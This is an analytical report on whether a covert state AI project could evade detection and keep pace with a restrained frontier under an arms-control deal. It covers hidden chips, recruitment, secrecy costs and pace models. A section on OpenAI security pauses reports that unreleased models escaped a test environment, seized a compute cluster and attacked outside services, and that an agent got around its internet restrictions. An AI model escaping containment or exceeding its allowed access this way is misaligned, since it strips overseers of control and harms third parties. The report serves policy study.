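Companies already carried out 68 percent of American research in 1964, much of it with federal money. The larger change has been in who chooses the projects, because a company that pays for its own research can ignore what the government wants.

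Defense's share fell even more steeply. War on the Rocks puts defense at about 85 percent of federal research funding in the Sputnik era and roughly 49 percent today. Multiplied by the federal shares of American research funding in 1957 and 2023, these figures imply that defense paid for about 53 percent of American research in 1957 and about 9 percent in 2023.

### Chips for missiles, then for everyone

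The semiconductor market shifted early from government to commercial buyers. The federal government bought 48 percent of American semiconductor shipments by value in 1960 but only 12 percent in 1977, according to Slomovic (1988) in *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper. Its purchases doubled in dollars over those years, but the commercial market grew much faster. The shift was more extreme for integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip. Governments bought all shipments in 1962 but only 10 percent in 1978, according to Mowery (2011) in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*.

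The military did more to start the chip industry by buying chips than by funding research. In the late 1950s, the Army, Navy and Air Force each funded its own approach to making electronics smaller. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit in 1958 without government money, and it didn't fit any of those programs. IBM then decided not to use integrated circuits in its main new line of computers. But NASA and the Air Force chose them for the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile, and these large orders brought prices down. Each doubling of total output cut the cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30 percent, according to a study that Mowery cites.

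The military also helped spread transistor technology. Managers at Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented in 1947, worried that the armed services would classify it, but the services didn't. In 1951, Bell Labs explained the technology to 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. If the transistor had been secret, far fewer companies would have worked on it, though nobody can say how fast the industry would have grown.

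Once chipmakers had enough commercial customers, many lost interest in military orders. The armed services wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, expected suppliers to make the same chip for decades, and ordered unpredictable quantities. Slomovic writes that the military found it increasingly hard to stay at the leading edge. In 1979, the Defense Department started its own program to develop very fast chips. The program met its first goals, but its cost rose from about \$200 million to nearly \$1 billion. The department bought chips openly, so its trouble came from its unusual needs in a mass market rather than from secrecy.

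### Who owns AI computing

Private companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing capacity in known AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines. But governments can rent time on commercial machines, so the ownership figures understate what they can use.

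The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The National Science Board reports in *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* that American businesses spent \$65 billion on AI research and development in 2023. That is more than a third of what the federal government spent on research across all fields that year.

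### Letting companies suggest the project

A government that specifies exactly what it wants can miss technology it has never heard of. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a US Air Force program that gives research contracts to small companies. Traditionally, the Air Force set narrow topics, such as a coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need.

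Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those ranked above a cutoff. Howell and colleagues compared companies just above the cutoff with companies just below it, because the two groups should have been about equally good. Comparing all winners with all losers would have been misleading, since better companies may win more contracts. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won one of these awards before.

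Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary military contract by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points, and of having a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, though it made a company more likely to win further awards from the same program.

The open competitions attracted younger companies with fewer defense contracts, but Howell and colleagues conclude that the freedom to propose ideas mattered in itself. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied under the narrow topics, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was loosely worded. Freedom helped, they conclude, partly because companies could show the Air Force uses for technology they were already developing for commercial customers.

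"Open" here refers to who may choose the topic, not who may learn the results, and none of the projects in either kind of competition was classified. A secret program can also leave its contractors free to choose a solution, as the CIA did with the U-2. The study therefore tests openness to new companies and ideas, and its results can't be used to estimate $s$, the fractional delay from secrecy.

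A covert project can't publish a call for proposals, so it can only ask for things its managers already know they need, from companies they already trust. It is unclear how much this would slow an AI project, because patents and venture capital are poor measures of progress toward a single goal.

### What a state project loses by leaving the market

Commercial AI companies have customers who help pay for the chips. OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 it used roughly half its computing capacity to run products for users and half for research and training. A hidden project with no customers could use all its chips for research and training, so with 100,000 chips it would have about as much capacity for that work as a company that had 200,000 and divided them as OpenAI does. But its sponsor would have to pay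 for all the chips and their replacements. The project would also lack complaints from users, which show developers where a model fails.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also build the data centers and fix broken machines. A covert project could rent small amounts through front companies, but a large order would attract attention, and the provider could see how the customer used the machines. For large-scale work, the project would have to own its chips and train its own repair staff.

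A covert team loses less access to shared software, because much of the software for training AI models is free for anyone to download. But the team can't easily ask the maintainers for help with an unusual problem without describing its hardware, so it would have to fix some faults itself that a company could report and leave to others.

The movement of staff between employers is harder to replace. In the early chip industry, people who left established companies took their skills with them and founded many of the new ones. Stanford University sent a young professor, James Gibbons, to work at Shockley Semiconductor to learn to make silicon devices and bring the techniques back. AI researchers also change jobs often. A covert project can hire a few of them, but after that, new methods reach it only through publications, spies or further hiring, while its commercial rivals keep learning from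 each new employee.

### What it can still read and download

Besides published papers, a covert team can use open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. With enough chips, it can study such a model and train it further without telling the developer.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. The six-month Chinese lag that 80,000 Hours reports is another rough guide, because most of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Both figures probably understate how far open models trail the frontier, since they compare released models and companies may be using better ones internally. The think tank IFP warns that the gap between internal and released models could grow as companies automate more of their own research.

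A few months is a short delay, but a covert team that downloads a model doesn't get its developers' tacit knowledge, and it would need some of that to train a better one. One shortcut is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. IFP wants the US government to help companies stop foreign rivals from distilling American models. A covert project could try to do so through ordinary customer accounts.

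The supply could also stop if developers decide that open releases are no longer profitable, or if a restraint deal forbids the release of models above some level. A covert project would keep everything it had already downloaded but would get no more free improvements.

### Secrecy inside AI companies

Leading AI companies have become more secretive without any government ordering it. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, amount of data or training time for several of their largest systems. It also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The average then fell to 40, according to a summary from Fudan University. Part of the drop may have come from new questions and companies added in the index's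 latest edition.

Some companies also restrict what their own staff may know. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had used "tents" while developing its o1 reasoning model, meaning that employees could discuss the model only with colleagues admitted to the project. This made work across teams difficult at first, and OpenAI later gave more people access to the parts they needed. In April 2025, the same newspaper reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. A former DeepMind researcher said that being unable to publish can ruin a research career. Quist described the same problem in classified laboratories, where it reduced motivation and recruitment.

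Evidence of how much these restrictions slow the companies is mostly anecdotal. The companies' rapid progress shows that the effect isn't crippling, but it could still be substantial. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If internal secrecy had made its researchers 20 percent less productive over that time, such rapid growth would have made the loss very hard to detect.

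The companies' secrecy didn't hold rivals back for long either. About four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model and described how it had trained it. As long as some capable company keeps publishing, a covert project can eventually learn many of its rivals' secrets for free.

### Security pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face, according to IFP. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account, says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. In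 September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

OpenAI announced the pauses publicly and made them to keep its models under control, so they are evidence that security can slow AI research, but not of how much hiding the research slows it. An open project with the same models would face the same problem, so the lost time shouldn't be counted in $s$. The first pause also lasted just two weeks, about 4 percent of a year, and stopped only part of the company's training.

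A covert project would have another reason to worry about such an escape, because an attack on an outside company could reveal that the project exists. Its managers might isolate their computers more strictly than OpenAI did, and work more slowly as a result. Nobody has measured this possible delay from secrecy.

### A national project that doesn't hide

A government could try to overcome the companies' lead by taking over their resources. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that can match people at most mental work. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what such a program could achieve if the US government pooled private computing capacity and spent about \$244 billion a year, the same share of national output as the Apollo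 program at its peak.

By their estimate, the project could have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2027. It could then train a model with about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took and 200,000 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a restraint deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the five leading American developers had about 6 million in total.

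Much of the gain would come from pooling resources that are now divided between companies. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing capacity as it would otherwise have, even without faster growth in computing. Losing that capacity is one disadvantage of having several companies that keep their chips and methods separate, though competition may also make each company work harder.

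The estimate is optimistic in some ways. Berg and Ho assume plenty of money and political support, and acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. They also note that developers need time for smaller trial runs before each big increase in scale, so four times the chips wouldn't make the work four times as fast.

A project of the size Berg and Ho describe could hardly be covert, though they don't say how secret it would be. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. The government might have to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first, much as Groves used wartime priorities. The companies that lost their chips would know where they had gone. A hidden project would be limited to the chips its sponsor could divert unnoticed.

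The government could still classify the national project's methods, as it did with the hydrogen bomb. It would then have to vet staff and compartmentalize the work, but the project could keep its size, its suppliers and its access to the electrical grid. But under a restraint deal, the other parties would see a project this large, so a state could run it only within the deal's limits or by openly breaking them.

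## Chips, researchers and ideas available to a covert AI project

A covert AI project would need chips that its sponsor could divert unnoticed, researchers who would keep quiet, and better methods than it started with. Almost all estimates of how much it could get come from people who want a restraint deal and so have some reason to expect cheating to fail. Most of them admit they are guessing.

### How many chips could stay hidden

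The most detailed estimate comes from a supplement on covert projects to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The team thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the true share lies in this range. The 1.5 percent that Alexander uses in Astral Codex Ten is just above this range, so it is closer to a bad case than to the team's best guess.

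In the Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That makes the range 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.5 million, nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the scenario's covert project has only about 500,000.

The numbers differ partly because the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection. Inspectors would keep looking for diverted chips after the deal began, and the project might lose some of them. Detection would explain the whole difference only if the project lost two thirds of its chips. But a scenario has to follow one possible course of events, and 500,000 is well within the team's range, so the smaller number may simply be an assumption made for that scenario.

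The estimate depends on the United States carrying out its side of the plan well. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the American government in the scenario makes only good decisions. A careless government would miss more chips, and a rival that prepared for longer than a year might divert more. The AI Futures Project also says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

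A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the halt agreement of Scher and colleagues, which MIRI staff helped write. This range covers all unmonitored chips, whoever holds them, so a single project would probably have fewer. The researcher expects the number to fall as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them, but knows of no good estimate of how long chips last.

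Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them small but known companies. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though most of the chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that have no reason to hide them.

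| Source | What the figure covers | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Chips a prepared Chinese effort could divert, before detection | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1 to 1.4% of 200 million |
| Plan A scenario | Chips the covert project has | 500,000 | 0.25% of 200 million |
| MIRI | All chips that escape monitoring | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05 to 2.5% of 20.2 million |
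| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips with no known owner | About 1 million | 5% of 20.2 million |

The last two rows treat each chip in Epoch AI's count as roughly one H100-equivalent. On that assumption, the MIRI researcher and the AI Futures Project disagree much less about the share of chips that would stay hidden than about the number. The scenario has ten times as many chips, so hiding the same share means hiding ten times as many. By this reasoning, a later deal would face larger covert projects even if inspectors were just as effective.

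If 5 percent of 200 million chips were unaccounted for, that would be 10 million, far above the AI Futures Project's range. But Epoch AI works from public information, while a deal would give inspectors the sales records of chip designers and manufacturers.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has located data centers holding only about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large data centers. Kokotajlo's 99 percent figure from the 80,000 Hours interview is an estimate of how much states could inspect, and nobody has yet found and checked that much.

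### How size affects the odds of detection

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Their main evidence is a test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

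Large data centers are also few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit all of them. A 2023 estimate puts the number above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is trying to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 500,000 chips in the Plan A scenario would fill five sites of 100,000. If each site had a 70 percent chance (an invented figure) of escaping notice for the first few years, and the chances were independent, the probability that all five escaped would be only $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. Investigators who find one site can also look for the others through shared staff and suppliers.

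Newer chips do more computing per watt, which helps a covert project. A 10-megawatt site built in 2029 will hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a project will be more capable by the time its site is large enough for satellites to find.

A deal could at least keep the hidden stock of chips from growing. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could therefore follow nearly every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and would only have to search for chips made before the deal. China is the hardest case because it already makes some AI chips with its own supply chain.

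### Key researchers and the risk of approaching them

The top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, but a MIRI researcher thinks only a few hundred people are critical to progress. The researcher guesses that algorithmic progress (improvement in methods that lets the same computing capacity produce a more capable system) would fall to perhaps 33 percent of its current rate if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI, but calls this an uncertain gut estimate.

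In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) uses a broader definition and estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. Scher also works at MIRI, so the two estimates are not independent.

If the top 500 produce two-thirds of progress, as guessed, and the other 4,500 company staff produce the remaining third, an average member of the top group contributes 18 times as much as an average member of the rest. Some of that difference surely comes from having more chips and better colleagues. A researcher who joined a small hidden project would lose both, so a project that hired 50 of the top 500 would get less than a tenth of the group's usual output.

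The best researchers are also the easiest to watch. MIRI's researcher thinks it doesn't look very hard to make sure that 500 specific people are not doing forbidden research. A covert project could avoid them and hire people no foreign agency is watching, but it would lose some of the talent it needs most. Many of the 500 also live in other countries, which limits its choice further.

Recruitment creates a risk even when it fails, because a candidate who turns the job down still knows about the offer. Scher considers 28 ways to verify a research ban and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects. He suggests large rewards, like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than \$2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to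 a whistleblower's whole family.

Even if no one comes forward, investigators could look for unusual hiring in financial records and interview researchers about their work since the ban. They could also pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepts. Such stings would make real recruitment harder, because candidates could not tell a genuine offer from a trap. Inspection rights may be less useful than they appear, though. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

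If each of $n$ people who know about a project has a chance $q$ of exposing it in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

$$p = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a project has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it each year. A project known to 500 people would then have a 39 percent chance of exposure each year, and one known to 50 would have a 5 percent chance.

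The Soviet biological weapons program survived for a long time with thousands of staff, which suggests that $q$ should not be set too high. If each worker had a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the program each year, somebody would almost certainly have done so early on. But the KGB watched the staff closely, and they had little chance to leave the country. A government with similar control over its AI researchers could also keep the risk low, though their results might be as poor as the Soviet program's.

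A ban would discourage some people from joining a covert project. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level once the work became a crime. Researchers are less likely to fear the law when their own government has asked them to break it, so he wants national leaders to declare that taking part is a serious offense even under orders. That could at least make recruits worry about prosecution by a later government.

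### Small experiments and the need to test at scale

Many improvements in AI methods have required few chips. Peter Barnett, another MIRI researcher, studied the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. According to MIRI, about two thirds required less capacity than 16 H100s provide, and about two thirds were developed in experiments that used fewer than 10^22 operations.

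Scher, a researcher at MIRI, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher infers that limits on chips alone, however well enforced, would prevent only about a third of such innovations.

That inference probably makes small experiments look more useful than they are. The study counts all innovations equally, however much each one contributed, and Scher cites later work which found that several of the most important ones give different benefits at small and large scale. The study also includes only ideas that worked well enough to be used in a leading model. A laboratory must also test ideas that fail, because it doesn't know in advance which ones will.

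Practitioners also report that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones, so a project has to test a promising method at scale before relying on it. Under the agreement that MIRI favors, anyone who trained a model with more than 10^22 operations on monitored chips would have to give the code to inspectors, who would check it for methods that are not on an approved list. A covert project would therefore have to run its large tests on its own hidden chips, because it could not secretly run them in a declared data center.

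How much this hinders the project depends on how many chips it has. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in AI training, and large training runs often reach around 40 percent of the maximum. At that rate, a single run would take roughly this long:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations (the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues) | 2 × 10^25 operations (about as many as GPT-4) |
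|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 28 hours |
| 1.5 million | 30 minutes | 9 hours |

These times assume that all the chips work together on one run, which is harder when they are at separate sites. Even so, a project with 500,000 chips could test ideas at the scale of GPT-4 every few days. A project with 10,000 chips could run about six such tests a year, but only if it did nothing else. The need to test at scale is therefore a serious obstacle at the bottom of MIRI's range and a fairly minor one at the top, except for methods whose benefits appear only in much larger runs.

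Scher notes that studies have reached different conclusions about how much a shortage of chips slows AI research in general. The AI Futures Project lists this question among the problems it most wants others to work on.

A covert project's access to outside ideas would depend on the kind of deal. Under Plan A, it would get published methods but no additional chips, so the plan is meant to make most progress come from larger training runs. The AI Futures Project also wants to find ways to encourage methods that work only at large scale, because these would help declared projects and be of little use to a covert one. Under a halt, most open research would stop and the covert project would have to make its own discoveries, though its researchers could still begin with experiments on a handful of chips.

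### AI agents in place of staff

If AI systems could do the research themselves, a covert project would need to hire, clear and keep silent far fewer people. Scher argues that most AI research today requires both experts and chips, but that chips alone will be enough once AI systems are capable enough. He wrote that people were still important in 2026 and that the balance would probably shift a great deal within several years. His forecast doesn't establish how many researchers a covert project could already do without.

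AI agents would also reduce several of the problems that secrecy causes with human staff. An agent doesn't wait eight months for a clearance or lose motivation because it can't publish. Managers would have less reason to divide the work into compartments, since they could let every copy read all the project's records without worrying that one would talk to a journalist. Replacing people with agents could therefore lower both $s$, the fractional delay from secrecy, and the risk of exposure.

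If AI agents let a project shrink from 500 people to 50, its yearly risk of exposure through its own staff would fall from 39 percent to 5 percent under the invented figures above. Whistleblowers and interviews would then be much less useful, and inspectors would have to rely more on finding the chips.

Some people would still have to know that the computers exist, including the technicians who install and repair them, the guards who protect the site, and the officials who approve the money. A technician could report the computers without knowing what they are used for.

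AI agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments, which matters far more to a project with 10,000 chips than to one with a million. A small staff with no outside critics may also not notice when an agent has misread a result or claimed success too early.

To keep its use of agents secret, the project would need to run a capable model on its own chips. If it used a company's service, the company could see its requests, and Scher suggests that a deal could require automated checks of such requests for forbidden research. The project could start from an open-weight model, use one from a company in its own country, or steal a better one.

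Theft would be especially valuable under Plan A. The declared projects would eventually build AIs about as able as the best human experts and make them available to everyone, but run them only in monitored data centers. A government that stole a copy could, if it had enough chips, run thousands of expert AI researchers without recruiting anyone. In the scenario, the parties are confident by January 2030 that they can prevent such theft. The AI Futures Project says that the date is not crucial, because the parties could stay paused until they were confident, but that the plan partly depends on them eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. Scher doubts that AI companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state.

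A MIRI researcher cites the automation of research as a main reason to reach a deal soon. If a deal begins while people still do the essential work, a cheating government has to recruit them and keep them quiet. Once AI can do that work, the government can secretly keep a copy of any research model it already has, and inspectors would find it very hard to prove that every copy had been deleted.

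## Whether a covert AI project could keep pace with a restrained frontier

A covert project with half a million chips and a few dozen good researchers would be far slower than the leading AI companies are now. But under a restraint deal, it would only have to be faster than developers who have agreed to slow down.

### Why Plan A expects a hidden project to fall behind

In the Plan A scenario, an unrestrained race would have reached superintelligence around 2031, about a year after the deal takes effect. In one branch, China cheats on the deal with a covert project. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement worked out from the branch's dates that this project would match top human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. The reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work.

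The team replied that progress depends mainly on computing capacity, and a covert project has very little. In the scenario, roughly half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, about 200 times the covert project's 500,000.

The team is worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress runs out of control. Astral Codex Ten gives an estimate of more than a decade for a hidden project to reach that point. The team sees around a 10 percent chance that such a project matches top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal itself dissolves or badly weakens by then.

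Plan A lets declared developers keep advancing mainly because the deal is not expected to last. Alexander notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the parties do nothing during the deal, they will be back where they started when it ends. In Plan A they raise the permitted level of AI together until the mid-2030s, then pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that AI might help prevent.

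Advancing the declared frontier also makes cheating less rewarding, because by the time a covert project builds an expert-level AI, everyone else will have had one for years. The team expects the declared AIs to help invent better lie detectors and inspection tools, which would make a covert project easier to find.

### A halt gives the covert project a fixed target

Under the halt that MIRI favors, the open frontier does not advance, so any covert progress narrows the gap. In the same discussion, one of Plan A's authors imagines a halt that has lasted until 2040 while negotiators argue about how to restart. In this scenario, a covert project with 100,000 chips has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The author thinks the same project would gain little under Plan A, but doesn't think it is obvious which plan is more robust to cheating.

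Another participant thinks a halt could better withstand covert projects if governments also destroyed many existing chips and the machines that make new ones. The participant believes most AI chips fail within about five years of use, so a covert project would shrink without new ones. Even with a smarter AI, its sponsor would have to build robots, factories and weapons to gain much power, and other countries would notice. Under Plan A, by contrast, a cheater with a smarter AI could try to seize some of the enormous data centers and robot factories that would already exist.

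This is a good argument that a covert lead would be worth less under a halt, but it doesn't show that a halt would prevent such a lead. The participant also thinks spies would have a more than 70 percent chance of finding the project. That estimate is only a guess, and the Soviet biological weapons program stayed largely hidden for more than seventeen years.

### A formula for the covert project's pace

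A simple formula shows how much the tightness of the deal matters. The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Let $C$ be the covert project's computing capacity and $L$ its research staff, each as a share of what open developers had for research when the deal began. Let $f$ be the fraction of its pace that remains after secrecy costs. If secrecy adds a fractional delay $s$, then $f = 1/(1+s)$. The project's pace, as a share of the unrestrained rate, is

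$$\text{pace} = f \times C^{0.5} \times L^{0.5}.$$

If $C = 0.005$ (the scenario's 500,000 chips out of 100 million), $L = 0.1$ and $f = 0.5$ (secrecy doubles the time), the pace is 0.5 × 0.071 × 0.316, or about 1.1 percent of the unrestrained rate.

Now suppose that both sides start from the same point, one year of unrestrained work away from a dangerous capability. The covert project needs about 89 years to get there, and the result depends on the deal:

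| Pace the deal allows the open frontier | Time the open frontier needs | Who gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the unrestrained rate | 10 years | Open frontier, by 79 years |
| 1% | 100 years | Covert project, by 11 years |
| Zero | Never | Covert project, unless someone stops it |

The shortage of chips slows the project the most, by a factor of 14, compared with about 3 for the shortage of researchers and 2 for secrecy. If the managers eliminated the entire slowdown attributed to secrecy, including the part from compartmentalization, the pace would rise only to 2.2 percent. If they had as many chips as the open developers, it would rise to 16 percent. Secrecy also causes much of the chip shortage, but the factor of 2 does not include that effect.

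Nobody has measured the exponents, which determine how much each input matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for thinking work in a similar formula, because labor makes up about 70 percent of research spending. That figure covers research in general, and AI research uses unusually expensive equipment, so the exponent for computing may be the larger one. Researchers might also duplicate each other's work, in which case doubling every input would produce less than twice the progress and the exponents would add up to less than one. The table shows the covert project's pace under each of these assumptions.

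| Exponents for computing and labor | Secrecy adds 25% to the time | Secrecy doubles it | Secrecy quadruples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 12% | 7.5% | 3.7% |

In the first three rows, a frontier held to 10 percent stays well ahead, and a frontier held to 1 percent may or may not. In the more worrying last row, which assumes that extra resources bring steeply diminishing returns, the open developers' 200-fold advantage in chips helps much less, and a covert project slowed only mildly by secrecy would outpace even the 10 percent frontier.

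The scenario's dates imply that the covert project takes about 14 years to do a year of unrestrained work, a pace of roughly 7 percent. This is several times faster than in the basic illustration, so Plan A doesn't depend on the covert project being that slow. The pace is also close to the middle of the last row, though the match may be a coincidence, since the team's model is far more detailed.

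### How far researchers can replace chips

The formula assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is above one when the two replace each other easily and near zero when each is useless without the other. The formula assumes an elasticity of one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. This reasoning gives an elasticity of about 2.6.

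But the best models also grew, so each experiment near the frontier needed more computing. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on how many such experiments a company could run. Experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, and the estimated elasticity was about zero. The two estimates are very different, and the data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing.

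The illustration can be redone with each estimate, giving computing and labor equal weight:

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with a tenth of the researchers | Pace with as many researchers as the open frontier |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.6 | 2.1% | 17% |
| 1 (the original formula) | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

With a tenth of the researchers, the covert project would fall behind a frontier restrained to 10 percent, whichever estimate is right. A much larger staff would change that only if extra researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. No government could hide that many people, but AI agents might do their work.

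### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the covert project's speed but does not include the starting gap. Suppose the project begins six months of unrestrained work behind the open frontier. At 1.1 percent of the unrestrained pace, it would need about 45 years to catch a frontier that had stopped, and more than 400 to catch one moving at 1 percent. At 7.5 percent, it would need about seven and eight years, respectively. A lead at the start of a halt is therefore useful, but how long it lasts depends heavily on untested assumptions.

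This analysis also leaves out how discoveries get harder as a field advances. A trailing project has easier discoveries left to make, and it can read about many of them. This should help it approach the frontier more than pull ahead of it.

Published ideas may matter more than anything the covert staff discover themselves, and the staff would need only enough skill to apply what they read. If open research doubled the efficiency of AI methods every two years, then after about 15 years 500,000 hidden chips could do as much as 100 million could when the deal began. If efficiency doubled every year, this would take less than eight years.

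AI agents could eventually supply most of the labor. In the formula, agents worth ten times the open frontier's original staff ($L = 10$) would raise the covert pace to about 11 percent. But agents run on chips, as Whitfill and Wu stress, and a project with half a percent of the chips can run only about half a percent as many agents as open developers with the same model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between better AI doing more research per chip and taking over tasks that only people could do before. The second would help a covert project especially, because its few researchers would otherwise slow all its other work. However, the paper's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which a covert project lacks most.

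An intelligence explosion also wouldn't proceed at a constant pace. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, each improvement could speed up the next by enough to overcome diminishing returns. Whitfill and Wu find this plausible without more chips if labor can easily replace computing power. If it can't, the process stalls unless ideas get easier to find as methods improve, which they doubt. So a covert project might progress slowly for years and then accelerate sharply, or its shortage of chips might hold it back indefinitely.

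### Published methods and cheaper ones

Many critics object to Plan A's rule that declared developers publish their research, since a cheat could read it too.

The Plan A team's main answer is to get most progress from additional chips, which a covert project can't copy. A member of the team repeats this in *Additional research for Plan A*. The team also expects companies to invest less in new methods if they can't keep those methods to themselves.

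That second argument is weak, because many researchers like to publish, and companies may have to allow it to attract good staff. According to a comment in the announcement's discussion, Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's authors, said on a podcast that he found this objection compelling and agreed that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown in methods must come from regulation. Another participant doubts that regulators could make methods improve less than half as fast, since agencies are slow and companies could disguise a powerful technique as a routine product improvement. If that is right, published research could help a covert project far more than Plan A expects.

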